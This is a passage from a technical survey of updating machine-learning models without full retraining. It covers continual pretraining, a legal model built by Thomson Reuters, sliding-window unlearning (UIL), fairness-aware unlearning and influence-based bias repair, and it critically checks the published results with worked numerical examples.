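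The overall loss was probably small partly because of accidental replay, since 60% to 70% of the web addresses in the new collections had appeared in earlier ones. The monthly collections in *TiC-LM* also overlap, yet models trained only on new data forgot the old pages. Those models went through 113 updates instead of one, and they were tested on how well they predicted the exact text of old pages. Li and colleagues found that methods without replay stayed competitive on unchanged facts from Wikipedia. Updates may therefore preserve general facts better than the details of particular pages.

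The updates were short. Increasing the data from 6 to 40 billion tokens helped only one of three models, and only slightly, and scores stopped improving after the first third of training. Öncel and colleagues tried between two and nine learning rates (the size of each training step) for each model and reported the best. An operator would also have to pay for those trial runs, and picking the best one makes the gains look somewhat larger. Repeating a run changed the scores by up to 0.015, about a third of the average gain.

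Training adapters improved a 3-billion-parameter model's score on recent events nearly as much as updating every parameter. The score rose from 0.484 to 0.540 with every parameter updated, and to 0.525 and 0.534 with adapters of rank 128 and 256. The differences between the updated scores are small and could be noise.

Öncel and colleagues compared each updated model with its old version but not with a retrained one, so their results don't show how much accuracy retraining would have added. They updated models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The gains remained when they then gave two of the models instruction training, but an operator using this method has to repeat that training after every update.

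### Specialising a model in law

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, wanted to add its own documents to a model that already followed instructions. Lorica interviewed the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron, for *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026). The company first tried simple fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) with low-rank adapters. The models got better at the target tasks, but their other abilities got worse.

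In the company's technical report, *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues report that they continued training open models on 200 billion tokens. About a third came from the company's documents, a third was synthetic text based on them, and a third was general data for replay. The models still lost general ability. Adapters, smaller training steps and shorter runs each reduced this loss, but reduced what the models learned about law by about as much. After the later training stages, none of these versions had better legal or general ability than a model that had skipped the new documents. Chen and colleagues also found that naive fine-tuning on example answers could quickly damage general ability, even with general data mixed in.

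They got better results by training hard on the new data and then averaging the parameters with the old ones:

merged parameters = c × updated parameters + (1 − c) × old parameters

The best results came from strong training and a small c. The four-record example shows why averaging can work. The line halfway between the old line and the line fitted to (3, 7) alone is y = 0.2 + 1.6x. Its total error is 6.64, compared with 7.06 for EWC, and computing it requires no old data and no estimate of which parameters matter.

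The next table gives scores out of 100 for the largest model. Qwen3.5 is the open model the process starts from. Snowdon is the same model after training to change its values. Thomson is based on Snowdon, according to *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026).

| Test | Qwen3.5 | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tasks | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Tax tasks | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
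| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |

Chen and colleagues report lower scores than Qwen3.5's in coding, factuality and robustness, though they name coding as the only area with mild forgetting. Most of the decline happened between Qwen3.5 and Snowdon, before the legal documents were added. Among these tests, only coding fell from Snowdon to Thomson, by one point. The later stages also included reinforcement learning and training on experts' preferences, so the table shows the effect of the whole procedure, not of the added data alone.

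Thomson Reuters cannot compare this approach with full retraining because it does not have Qwen3.5's original training data. Many companies that build on open models also lack the original data. The final training run cost less than $450,000 in GPU time, while the whole project, including staff and earlier experiments, cost about $40 million.

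## Experiments that remove old data and add new data in one update

Adding new data is not always enough. If a recession changes which borrowers default, a model trained partly on earlier loans still reflects a relation that no longer holds. A lender can drop those loans by training on a sliding window of recent data, but this usually means retraining from scratch every time the window moves. In *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift*, Woźniak, Klonowski and colleagues (2026) propose updating the existing model instead. When new data arrive, their method, UIL ("Unlearned and Iteratively trained cLassifier"), unlearns the oldest data in the window and then trains the same model on the new data.

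### What a sliding window costs

Retraining on a sliding window already takes less compute than retraining on all past data. In the earlier example of a lender that retrains monthly for five years, the 60 runs process a total of 1,830 months of data if they use all past loans, and 654 months with a 12-month window.

*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, a study from Delft, found a smaller saving because its tests were short. With retraining on a fixed schedule, a sliding window used almost 25% less energy than training on the full history, and accuracy hardly changed. The two approaches ranked disk failures equally well, the window did slightly better on Alibaba's jobs, and the full history did up to 1.5% better on Google's, where the study had only 29 days of data.

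Retraining on a sliding window still repeats a lot of work. If the window holds ten blocks of data and each retraining takes 20 epochs, the training program goes through every record 200 times before dropping it. UIL is meant to avoid this repetition.

### The two procedures and their computing cost

Both procedures divide the data into chunks, which are consecutive blocks of m records, and keep a window of L chunks.

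| Stage | Sliding-window retraining | UIL |
|---|---|---|
| First L chunks | Train the model on each chunk as it arrives | Train the model on each chunk as it arrives |
| Each later chunk | Reset the model to new random parameters | Unlearn the oldest chunk in the window |
| | Train on the latest L chunks together | Train on the new chunk alone |

Woźniak and colleagues unlearn old data with the Newton step of Guo and colleagues. They need only its effect on predictions, not its privacy guarantee. UIL has to store each chunk in the window until it unlearns it, so it saves computation but very little storage.

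Write E for the number of epochs in a full retraining, e for the number in an update, and p for the number of parameters. The costs are roughly

sliding window: L × m × E × p

UIL: ((1 + e) × m + k × i) × p

The 1 in the second formula stands for one pass over the oldest chunk to compute its gradient. The term k × i is the computation needed to apply the inverse Hessian, whose effect UIL estimates in i solver steps on a random sample of k records, without building the matrix. The table leaves out p, which is the same in both formulas, and assumes 20 epochs for retraining, 2 for the update, a sample of 100 records and 50 solver steps.

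| Window | Chunk size | Sliding window (gradient evaluations) | UIL (gradient evaluations) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 chunks | 1,000 | 200,000 | 8,000 | 25 |
| 50 chunks | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 125 |
| 10 chunks | 100 | 20,000 | 5,300 | 3.8 |

UIL needs the same amount of computation regardless of window length, so it is better suited to long windows. It is less suited to small chunks because its solver does the same amount of computation however few records arrive.

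Sliding-window retraining took 6.27 to 6.67 seconds per batch and UIL took 2.04 to 2.19, so UIL was about three times faster, much less than the formula's factor of 25. Woźniak and colleagues put the settings of their runs in a code repository and not in the paper, so the two ratios can't be compared from the paper alone. Part of the gap may arise because the formula counts a solver step on one record as one gradient evaluation, although the step usually takes at least twice as much computation.

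Computing was $4,000 of our lender's $10,000 retraining cost, so a 25-fold speed-up would save $3,840, only about 1.4 times the roughly $2,700 that a threefold speed-up would save.

### Why errors build up

UIL can fit the new window worse than retraining does, as the earlier example with four records shows. The window holds (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the model is y = x. Then (3, 7) arrives and (0, 0) drops out. Retraining on the new window gives y = −2.67 + 3x. UIL first unlearns (0, 0), which changes nothing because the line already fits the other two records perfectly. Training on (3, 7) alone then gives y = 0.4 + 2.2x. This line's total squared error on the new window is 10.4, compared with 2.67 after retraining.

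The next update makes this worse. It starts by unlearning (1, 1), and the correct line through the two remaining records is y = −8 + 5x. The Newton step from the retrained line gives exactly this line, but the same formula applied from UIL's line gives y = 13.2 − 2.6x, whose slope has the wrong sign.

The formula fails because the Newton step requires a model at the lowest loss for its window, and UIL's model is not there, having just trained on the newest data alone. The retrained line passes below (1, 1) and UIL's passes above it, so the two corrections have opposite signs. A window of three records exaggerates the effect. If ten chunks are alike and the loss is a squared error, removing one enlarges any existing gap between UIL and the retrained model by a ninth.

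Guo and colleagues found a related problem for linear models. The worst-case gradient left over after a series of removals grows in proportion to the number of removals, because each removal adds error without correcting the earlier errors.

### The error bound

Woźniak and colleagues prove a limit on the damage after a sudden change in the data. They measure the distance between UIL's parameters and those of a model retrained on the same window, and assume that each update adds at most δ to it. This δ is the sum of the error from imperfect unlearning and the error from forgetting the retained chunks while training on the new one. After L updates, the window contains only new data and the distance is at most Lδ. The expected loss on new data then satisfies

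loss of UIL ≤ loss of retraining + (β/2) × (Lδ)²

β limits how fast the gradient can change as the parameters change. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the extra loss is at most 0.005 when L = 10 and at most 0.125 when L = 50.

The proof assumes that the loss is smooth (finite β) and strongly convex. ResNet18, the deep network in the experiments, does not have a strongly convex loss, so the bound does not apply to it. The proof also starts from a model trained on the whole first window at once, whereas UIL trains on the first L chunks one at a time, so its model has probably already forgotten some of them.

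They conclude that UIL can run indefinitely if the window is short or δ is negligible, but that with a long window the operator should occasionally retrain in full to remove the accumulated error. The reasoning behind the bound supports a stricter rule, because errors keep adding up after the window has turned over. The number of updates since the last full retraining therefore matters even when the window is short.

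They are more optimistic about data without drift. In that case, training on each new chunk pulls the model back towards the right parameters and shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − ημ, where η is the learning rate and μ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The distance then settles at

((1 − ημ) × unlearning error + forgetting error) / (ημ)

If ημ is 0.2 and both errors are 0.01, the formula gives a limit of 0.09. But it treats the unlearning error as fixed and ignores the enlargement by a ninth. Including the enlargement raises the limit to 0.16, and if ημ is 0.1 or less, the distance never levels off.

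Occasional retraining reduces the saving but doesn't remove it. In the example with 200,000 and 8,000 gradient evaluations, one full retraining in every 25 updates raises the average to 15,680 per update, so the saving falls from 25-fold to about 13-fold. At the measured speeds, UIL with one retraining in every ten updates would be about 2.5 times faster than retraining every time.

Another option is to compute the gradient on the nine retained chunks instead of on the oldest chunk. A Newton step on that gradient also corrects earlier errors, and with a squared-error loss it reaches the right parameters from any starting point. This would raise UIL's computation in the example from 8,000 to 16,000, and retraining would still take 12.5 times as much.

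### Results on four image streams

Woźniak and colleagues built their streams from two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The data in each stream changes suddenly, and the model classifies each chunk before training on it.

In the MNIST streams, the images change from clean to noisy or from noisy to clean. The digits keep their labels, so this is mainly covariate shift. In the Fashion-MNIST streams, the model classifies clothes as fashionable or unfashionable, and the definition of fashionable changes. In one stream, T-shirts, pullovers, coats and sneakers count as fashionable at first, and trousers, dresses and sandals do later. Another stream reverses this order. This is concept drift, because the labels change while the images stay the same.

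The table shows how many chunks each method needed to recover after the change, and how far its performance deteriorated, in percent. SW stands for sliding-window retraining.

| Stream | Recovery, SW | Recovery, UIL | Largest deterioration, SW | Largest deterioration, UIL | Average deterioration, SW | Average deterioration, UIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean to noisy | 17.00 | 6.33 | 69.21 | 53.52 | 16.72 | 4.36 |
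| MNIST, noisy to clean | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 4.87 | 17.73 | 2.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts first | 10.33 | 13.00 | 69.21 | 47.54 | 7.92 | 7.87 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trousers first | 13.33 | 47.00 | 72.35 | 63.23 | 7.68 | 9.68 |

UIL recovered faster than retraining on both MNIST streams and more slowly on both Fashion-MNIST streams. In the worst case it needed 47 chunks to recover, 3.5 times as many as retraining. For a lender that receives one chunk of data a month, that would take nearly four years.

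Some of the deterioration figures must be wrong. For sliding-window retraining on the noisy-to-clean stream, the average (17.73) is larger than the maximum (0.41), so neither figure is reliable. The figure 69.21 also appears for two different datasets, which looks like a copying error. The recovery counts have no such problem, but the paper doesn't report how much they varied between runs, so the difference between 10.33 and 13 chunks could easily be chance.

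Woźniak and colleagues suggest that changing the meaning of a category is harder for approximate unlearning to handle than adding noise, because it affects the structure of the classes. This is consistent with the split between the two collections, but it doesn't explain the gap between 13 and 47 chunks, since both Fashion-MNIST streams use the same two definitions.

Drift is also difficult for the Newton step. Guo and Cao showed that the step becomes less accurate when the removed data differ from the rest, and after a sudden change the oldest chunk always differs from the newest. They used Guo and colleagues' method to remove an unrepresentative set of MNIST images from a small network. The resulting network had an F1 score of 92.35, against 96.29 for a retrained one. Part of that gap comes from the noise needed for a privacy certificate, which an update for drift could leave out.

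Woźniak and colleagues also did not compare UIL with a model that trains on each new chunk and unlearns nothing. Such a model also adapts quickly, because it forgets old data as it trains on new data, whereas a model retrained on a window of ten chunks is still using seven old ones three chunks after the change. UIL's fast recovery on MNIST may come from its training step, in which case the unlearning adds computation for no benefit.

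### Changes that need no unlearning

When a definition changes, as in the Fashion-MNIST streams, removing the old data may be unnecessary, because the pictures are still good examples and only their labels are out of date. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) describes a method that keeps the old records. It finds those the new rule could affect, relabels them, and trains the existing model further on them together with a sample of unaffected records. For example, if a bank lowers its limit for suspicious payments from 5,000 to 3,000, only payments between the two amounts need a new label.

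In tests on financial, demographic, security and network data, the method reprocessed 14.7% of the old records and took 179 seconds per update, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining. It caught 94.6% of the affected records, so about one in twenty of these kept an outdated label. The method needs an explicit rule describing the change, so a lender could use it after changing its own definition of default, but not when a recession changes borrowers' behaviour in ways no rule describes.

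When the fault is in the inputs, an operator may not need to change the model. Artelt, Malialis and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Unlearning of Concept Drift with Autoencoders*, use "unlearning" in a different sense. They leave the models unchanged and learn a transformation that makes new data look like data from before the change. This needs no labels, and one transformation serves every model that uses the same data. They tested it on a simulated water network where one sensor became faulty, using 31 models that predict pressure. Their main results leave out 62 of the 200 scenarios because the transformation could not be made to work there, so they measure its performance only in scenarios where it worked.

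### Other combined updates

No one appears to have published a repetition of the UIL experiment, but other researchers have combined removing and adding data in different ways. The tree-updating method in *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* can do both, and the paper times them separately. The next table sums the two times to estimate how long one step of a sliding window takes.

| Dataset (training records) | Training from scratch | Replacing 0.1% of records | Replacing 1% of records |
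|---|---|---|---|
| Credit records (105,000) | 1.8 s | 0.4 s | 0.7 s |
| Forest cover (290,506) | 9.3 s | 1.2 s | 3.7 s |
| SUSY, physics (2.5 million) | 64.9 s | 14.2 s | 46.1 s |
| HIGGS, physics (5.5 million) | 177.1 s | 45.5 s | 146.4 s |

Replacing 1% of the largest dataset takes only 17% less time than retraining. A lender that trains on the latest 12 months of data replaces about 8% of its records every month, so it would probably do better to retrain the trees.

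Adding or removing a random 1% of the credit records left the test error unchanged at 6.3%, but this was an easier problem because a random sample introduces no drift. Another test used data in time order. It started with a model trained on the oldest block, added nine later blocks, and then removed them, newest first. Exact removal would have restored the original error, but the error ended 14% below it on temperature records and 8% above it on web traffic.

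Removing data repeatedly can work well when no data is added in between. *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (2025) reports 98.58% test accuracy on one dataset for a method that handles a stream of deletion requests, compared with 99.00% for retraining. The method's accuracy fell to 98.09% without a gradient from the original training data.

Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, argue that alternating the two operations is unreliable. Each removal changes the starting point of the next update, and later training can bring back what a removal suppressed. Their method scores every weight twice, by the average squared gradient on the data to keep and on the data to delete. It then treats the weights as follows:

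- It freezes weights that matter only to the data being kept.
- It resets weights that matter only to the deleted data to random values and reuses them for new learning.
- It changes weights that matter to both in a direction that raises the loss on the deleted data but, for a small enough step, leaves the loss on the kept data almost unchanged.
- It leaves the remaining weights free to learn new data.

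Vahedifar and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best competing method at both learning and deletion. They designed it for new tasks that arrive one after another, with deletion requests in between, and not for removing old data that have become misleading. To preserve earlier abilities, the method also trains the updated model to match the outputs of a copy made before the deletion. They acknowledge that the copy's relative scores for the remaining classes still reflect the deleted data, which would be a problem for an erasure request.

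## Experiments on fairness after data are removed

The tests so far mostly compared updated and retrained models on accuracy, speed and traces of deleted data. A lender also needs to know whether a deletion widens gaps between groups. Some researchers instead delete chosen training records to close such gaps.

### Who asks for deletion

Deletion can hurt a group even if the lender retrains in full. Suppose group B supplied 10,000 of 100,000 loan records and half of its borrowers ask for erasure. B's share of the data falls from 10% to 5.3%, so mistakes about B count for less in the training loss. *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that a group's performance drops when most of the forget set comes from it. For exact unlearning, it proposes reweighting the remaining data. In the example, each remaining B record would count twice, which restores B's share to 10%.

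Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, warn of a feedback loop. If predictions for a group get worse after deletions, more of its members may ask to have their data deleted, making the predictions worse again.

### Why a fairness penalty complicates deletion

A lender can train for fairness by adding a penalty to the loss. Oesterling and colleagues use one that compares people across groups:

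penalty = (average over all pairs, one person from A and one from B, of [A's score − B's score])²

The score is the weighted sum of features, before the model converts it into a probability. A pair of people with different outcomes counts as zero.

The ordinary loss has one term per borrower, so deleting a borrower removes one term. Guo and colleagues' Newton step relies on this, because it needs only the deleted record's gradient to determine what to undo. The penalty has no term that belongs to one person. Suppose every borrower repaid, group A has three borrowers with scores of 2, 3 and 7, and group B's average score is 2. The averages differ by 2, so the penalty, which is the square of that difference, is 4. If the borrower with a score of 7 leaves, A's average falls from 4 to 2.5 and the penalty falls to 0.25. If B's average had been 7, the same deletion would have raised the penalty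 from 9 to 20.25. The right correction therefore can't be computed from the deleted record alone.

The penalty is also an imperfect substitute for equalized odds, although Oesterling and colleagues write that it optimises directly for that criterion. It averages the score differences between groups over both outcomes before squaring. If A's repayers score higher than B's and A's defaulters score lower than B's, the two differences can cancel, making the penalty zero even though both error rates differ between the groups.

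### The fair unlearning update

Oesterling and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. Compute the deleted record's gradient for the ordinary loss.
2. Add the gradient of the penalty over everyone and subtract the gradient of the penalty over the people who remain.
3. Multiply the result by the inverse Hessian of the remaining data's full loss, penalty included, and add it to the parameters.
4. Hide the remaining error with noise, as in certified removal.

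The first three steps amount to a Newton step on the loss that a retrained model would minimise. The penalty is quadratic in the parameters, so its gradient changes linearly and it adds no approximation error of its own. But the penalty can make the step longer, which increases the error from the logistic loss.

When expanded, the squared penalty has a term for every combination of two people from A and two from B. Oesterling and colleagues rearrange the sums so that, after some preparation, deleting k of n records takes work proportional to kn + k². It could take even less, because the penalty depends only on how many people have each combination of group and outcome and on the totals of their features. An operator could therefore keep four running totals and adjust one per deletion.

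They also prove a limit on the gradient left after the update, which determines how much noise the certificate needs. The proof miscounts the terms that a deletion removes. With two people in A and one in B there are four terms, and deleting one person from A removes three of them, but the paper's formula gives one. In a group of 1,000, a given person appears in about 0.2% of the terms, but the formula gives 0.0001%. The corrected limit still shrinks as the dataset grows, but it is much larger than the published one, especially for deletions from a small group. A second limit, computed from the actual data, avoids the miscount. They report the lower ε from the two limits, so their certificates are sound wherever the second limit gave the lower value.

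Another theorem bounds how much the updated model's equalized odds gap can exceed the retrained model's, and this bound shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. The theorem therefore guarantees the lender a fair model only if retraining would have produced one.

### Results by race

Oesterling and colleagues tested logistic regression on three datasets, grouping people by race. COMPAS records whether criminal defendants reoffended, Adult records who has a high income, and HSLS is a survey of American high-school students. The table shows the results after they randomly deleted 20% of the training data.

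| Data | Accuracy, ordinary retraining | Accuracy, retraining with penalty | Accuracy, fair unlearning | Time, retraining with penalty | Time, fair unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.4% | 64.2% | 64.2% | 3.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Adult | 81.7% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 31.2 s | 8.5 s |
| HSLS | 72.4% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 12.4 s | 5.7 s |

Fair unlearning was 2 to 19 times faster than retraining, but inverting the Hessian in advance took another 0.2, 6.2 and 5.0 seconds. If a lender has to do that for a single request, the advantage on HSLS almost disappears (10.7 seconds for unlearning against 12.4 for retraining). Retraining took less than 40 seconds in every timed case, so the time saved matters little unless requests arrive constantly.

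Oesterling and colleagues report the equalized odds gaps only in graphs. The gaps for fair unlearning stayed close to those for retraining with the penalty, and were smaller than those for the Newton step, SISA and another approximate method called PRU. But those three methods were applied to models trained without the penalty, so the difference mostly reflects how the original model was trained. The plain Newton step often matched ordinary retraining exactly, including its larger gap. SISA and PRU varied more and sometimes had wider gaps than retraining.

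Accuracy was a poor indicator of fairness problems. One test deleted a tenth of the Adult data, all from the minority group, which had made up only about a tenth of the dataset. Accuracy was 81.2% before the deletion and 81.6% after retraining with the penalty, but the equalized odds gap varied widely between runs because almost no minority-group records remained for the penalty to use.

### SISA and one-sided deletion

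Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, compared SISA and AmnesiacML with full retraining. During training, AmnesiacML saves the changes that each batch of records makes to the parameters. To delete a record, it subtracts the changes made by every batch that contained it, which also removes what the model learned from the other records in those batches. The experiments used a small neural network and three datasets (Adult, COMPAS and a Portuguese bank's marketing records), with groups defined by sex, race or age.

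Random deletion of 1% to 20% of the data had no consistent effect on fairness. Zhang and colleagues then deleted half of one group's records, first from the advantaged group and then from the disadvantaged one, using a variant of SISA that puts the people most likely to request deletion in the same shards. They measured how far the ratio of the groups' approval rates is from 1. In the invented lending example, this distance is 0.11 for the old model and 0.35 for the new one. The SISA variant had the best value in nine of ten combinations of dataset, group and deletion. The fairness of the retrained model hardly changed.

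Bourtoule and colleagues warned that such sharding could make predictions less fair, and Oesterling and colleagues cite Koch and Soll (2023), who show that SISA harms minority classes. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a minority class is a rare outcome, not a group of people. SISA was also up to 10% less accurate than retraining on the two larger datasets before any data were deleted. A less accurate model can have smaller gaps between groups because it distinguishes less between people in general. The sharding also requires the lender to know in advance which group will ask for deletion. Zhang and colleagues give no running times.

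### Two other meanings of fairness

Tran and Woo (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness in Machine Unlearning*, define "fairness gap" differently, as the difference between the most and least variable classes of picture, based on how much an image classifier's internal features vary within each class. Their dataset, CIFAR-10, contains no people, so the results don't measure fairness between demographic groups.

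In one experiment, all the trucks were removed from the training data, and the test images were altered very slightly to mislead the models. The retrained ResNet50 network classified 52% of these altered images correctly. Five approximate methods scored between 12% and 45%, although some had matched or nearly matched the retrained network's accuracy on unaltered images. The least disruptive method, further training on the retained data, took an eighth as many epochs as the original training and had a fairness gap close to the retrained network's. However, it classified only 25% of the altered images correctly, so a small fairness gap did not guarantee robustness.

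Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar outcomes, whatever their group. In *GUIC*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2026) show how a deletion can violate this requirement. In their example, a model trained only for accuracy would give three similar loan applicants interest rates of 5%, 7% and 9%. Adding a fairness constraint between each pair brings all three rates to 7%. Deleting the middle applicant's data on request removes two of the three constraints, and the other two rates move to 6% and 8%, although nothing about the applicants themselves has changed.

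GUIC works on graphs, where the model also uses data about the people each person is linked to. It replaces the deleted person with a stand-in so that the neighbours keep their constraints. The stand-in has the person's features, without the component that most affects the loss and with a little added noise. GUIC then takes a Newton step to remove the person's effect on predictions, makes a second change to restore fairness, and adds noise to obtain a certificate.

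The table compares the method with full retraining and four other unlearning methods. A higher fairness score means that unlearning disturbs the ranking of similar people less. The Bail dataset covers 18,876 American defendants, and the other two datasets come from a Slovak social network.

| Data | Accuracy, retraining | Accuracy, GUIC | Accuracy, other methods | Fairness score, retraining | Fairness score, GUIC | Fairness score, other methods |
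|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 80.3 | 78.7 | 77.3–79.8 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 56.5–57.4 |
| Pokec-z | 68.0 | 67.9 | 67.2–68.7 | 67.4 | 65.8 | 43.3–49.0 |
| Pokec-n | 66.1 | 63.2 | 63.1–64.4 | 63.3 | 61.1 | 40.1–43.8 |

GUIC kept nearly all of the retrained model's fairness score and ran at least three times faster than retraining. It was up to 2.9 points less accurate than the retrained model, and on every dataset at least one other method was more accurate than GUIC. Wang, Liu and Zhang report no gaps between racial or regional groups.

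The stand-in is hard to reconcile with an erasure request. The Bail records have 18 features, so removing one component leaves the other 17 dimensions almost unchanged. The certificate limits what the released model reveals, but a lender that kept the stand-in for later updates would still store most of the person's record.

### Measuring a record's influence on a gap

Deletion can also be a way to repair an unfair model. The lender first has to work out which records cause the gap. Removing a record shifts the parameters by about H⁻¹ times the record's gradient, as in the Newton step. The gap is a function of the parameters, so the chain rule gives

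change in gap ≈ (gradient of the gap) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the record's loss)

Suppose the four-record line from the deletion example, y = −0.8 + 2.2x, predicts a credit score, and the average x is 3 for applicants in group A and 1 for those in group B. The gap between the groups' average predictions is twice the slope, or 4.4. The table compares the formula's estimate of the change, using the Hessian of all four records, with the true change after refitting.

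| Record removed | Estimated change in gap | True change in gap |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | +0.48 | +1.60 |
| (1, 1) | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| (2, 2) | +0.32 | +0.46 |
| (3, 7) | −0.72 | −2.40 |

The estimates identify the right record and have the right signs, but they are too small, for the same reason as in the deletion example. The error grows as the lender removes more records at once, even in a large dataset.

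Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, turned this into a repair method. (The infinitesimal jackknife is a statistician's name for this kind of estimate.)

1. Measure the gap on held-out data and compute its gradient, using a smooth version of the gap.
2. Multiply that gradient by the inverse Hessian, which takes one approximate calculation for the whole dataset.
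3. For each training record, take the product with the record's gradient to get its influence.
4. Remove the most harmful records in order, by editing the parameters, and stop when the gap on the held-out data no longer falls.

The printed formula for the shift leaves out a division by the number of records, which would make the step far too long. However, the method also tunes the step length on the held-out data, which can correct for this.

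Sattigeri and colleagues tested the method on neural networks. The demographic parity gap between men and women on Adult fell from 18 percentage points to 1, and the gap between Black and white Californians in predictions of public health insurance fell from 22 points to 1. They also tested classifiers that detect toxic online comments, built on a frozen BERT language model, and compared comments that mention Muslims with all others. For one of these classifiers, the gap fell from 26.1 points to 0.8, while balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic and harmless comments, fell from 59.3% to 58.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so the classifier was only slightly better than chance to begin with. Training with a fairness penalty left a gap of 5.4 points and a balanced accuracy of 58.2%.

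They mainly compare the method with other fairness methods, not with a model retrained without the harmful records, and they give no running times. The method needs the original training data and a record of which group each person in the held-out data belongs to.

Fast Model Debiasing (Ruizhe Chen et al., 2023) does not use the original data. It takes one Newton step on a small set of counterfactual examples, in which the attribute that misleads the model is changed or removed. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal, 2025) gives a form of this step that lowers the loss on the new examples, which makes it closer to an incremental update than to a removal.

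### Repairing image classifiers

Aylapuram and colleagues compared full retraining with four methods that need less computation, using three sets of photographs. Only CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, involves groups of people. The model predicts whether a person is smiling, and the training data contain about 60,000 smiling women but only 10,000 smiling men. The table gives the change in each gap relative to the original model, so a negative number is an improvement.

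| Method | Test accuracy | Change in demographic parity gap | Change in equalized odds gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.2% | – | – | 1,582 s |
| Full retraining without the biased data | 92.3% | +30% | −2% | 1,310 s |
| Gradient ascent | 50.9% | −97% | −98% | 80 s |
| Low-rank adapters | 88.3% | +12% | −19% | 1,024 s |
| SCRUB | 91.0% | −58% | +71% | 741 s |

Full retraining widened the demographic parity gap by almost a third, so a lender using a method that matched retraining exactly would also have ended up with a less fair model by that measure.

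The abstract highlights the 97% improvement in fairness and describes the accuracy loss as minimal, but the model that achieved this improvement was only 50.9% accurate on a binary classification task. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, had made the classifier nearly useless, and a model that gives everyone much the same answer has hardly any gap between groups. Aylapuram and colleagues acknowledge the steep loss of performance when they discuss the results. They still give this model the highest combined score of the three methods, using a formula that weights speed four times as heavily as accuracy.

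SCRUB trains a copy of the model to imitate a teacher on the retained data and to differ from it on the forget set. In these experiments, the teacher was a model trained only on the retained data. SCRUB's 741 seconds are less than the time taken to train the teacher, so they evidently exclude that training. With it included, SCRUB would take about 2,050 seconds, more than full retraining.

The alternatives to retraining were no faster on the other two datasets either. Aylapuram and colleagues removed distant shots from a collection of bird photographs, because some species appear mostly at a distance. Retraining took 222 seconds and the alternatives took 233 to 299. Fast Model Debiasing cut the demographic parity gap between near and distant shots by 95%, about as much as retraining did. But it lowered test accuracy from 78.7% to 65.1%, and retraining lowered it to 63.0%.

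The third dataset was CIFAR-10 with a red patch added to half the bird pictures so that the model would learn to rely on it. Retraining without those pictures took 210 seconds, cut the gap by 83% and lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 75.7%. Adapters were the only alternative to retraining that was faster, at 198 seconds. They cut the gap by 30% and kept accuracy at 79.0%. Fast Model Debiasing made the gap 35% larger. It trained the model on copies of the bird pictures with the patch covered, and the model apparently learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of a bird too.

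### Reducing a record's weight instead of deleting it

A lender must remove a whole record to comply with an erasure request, but not to repair a fairness gap. Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Erasure* that methods designed for fairness still either keep or remove each record entirely, an approach carried over from privacy work. They attribute much of the accuracy lost in such repairs, which they call over-unlearning, to this approach. Their method gives records adjustable weights instead.

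The four-record example shows the advantage. With (3, 7) at full weight, the gap is 4.4 and the total squared error on the four records is 4.80.

| Weight of (3, 7) | Gap | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.40 | 4.80 |
| 0.5 | 3.85 | 5.40 |
| 0.25 | 3.26 | 7.31 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 16.00 |

Halving the weight narrows the gap by about a quarter as much as deletion does and adds a twentieth as much error. A lender that needs a gap below 3.5 can use a weight of 0.25, which adds less than a quarter as much error as deletion.

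Sattigeri and colleagues considered weights of this kind in 2022 but decided against them. They expected that choosing weights only to shrink the gap would give fair but inaccurate models, and they thought a list of dropped records would be easier to interpret. Computing the weights would also have required many Hessian calculations. An earlier version of *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports gains in fairness, robustness and accuracy with a few seconds of computing.

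### Repairing models that use graphs

In graph data, a fairness gap may come from links between records instead of the records themselves. If a lender's model uses data about an applicant's contacts, and people mostly know others in their own group, the links can reveal group membership even when the applicant's own features don't. Kose, Mateos and Shen (2025) developed a method that finds the features and parts of the graph that cause bias in a trained model, then removes their effect with one Newton step and no further training.

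Wang, Liu and Zhang found that this method's accuracy was within 2.4 points of full retraining on all three graphs. Its individual fairness score was 57.2 on Bail and 43.8 on Pokec-n, compared with 72.8 and 63.3 for retraining. They attribute the difference to the method being built to remove existing bias, not to handle ordinary deletion requests. A lender that used such a method to repair its model would still need another method for borrowers' erasure requests.

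## Experiments that correct fairness while the model stays fixed

Most of the repairs in the previous section changed the model's parameters. Some lenders can't do that because a vendor owns the model or it is too large to retrain. They can still change the model's inputs or how they use its scores, and train only the part that makes the change.

### Changing the inputs

In its main form, the AdapFair preprocessor of Huang and colleagues has a separate transformation T of the features for each group. If f is the fixed classifier, training looks for the pair that minimises

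λ × [average loss of f(T(x)) against the true outcomes] + (1 − λ) × W(scores in group A, scores in group B)

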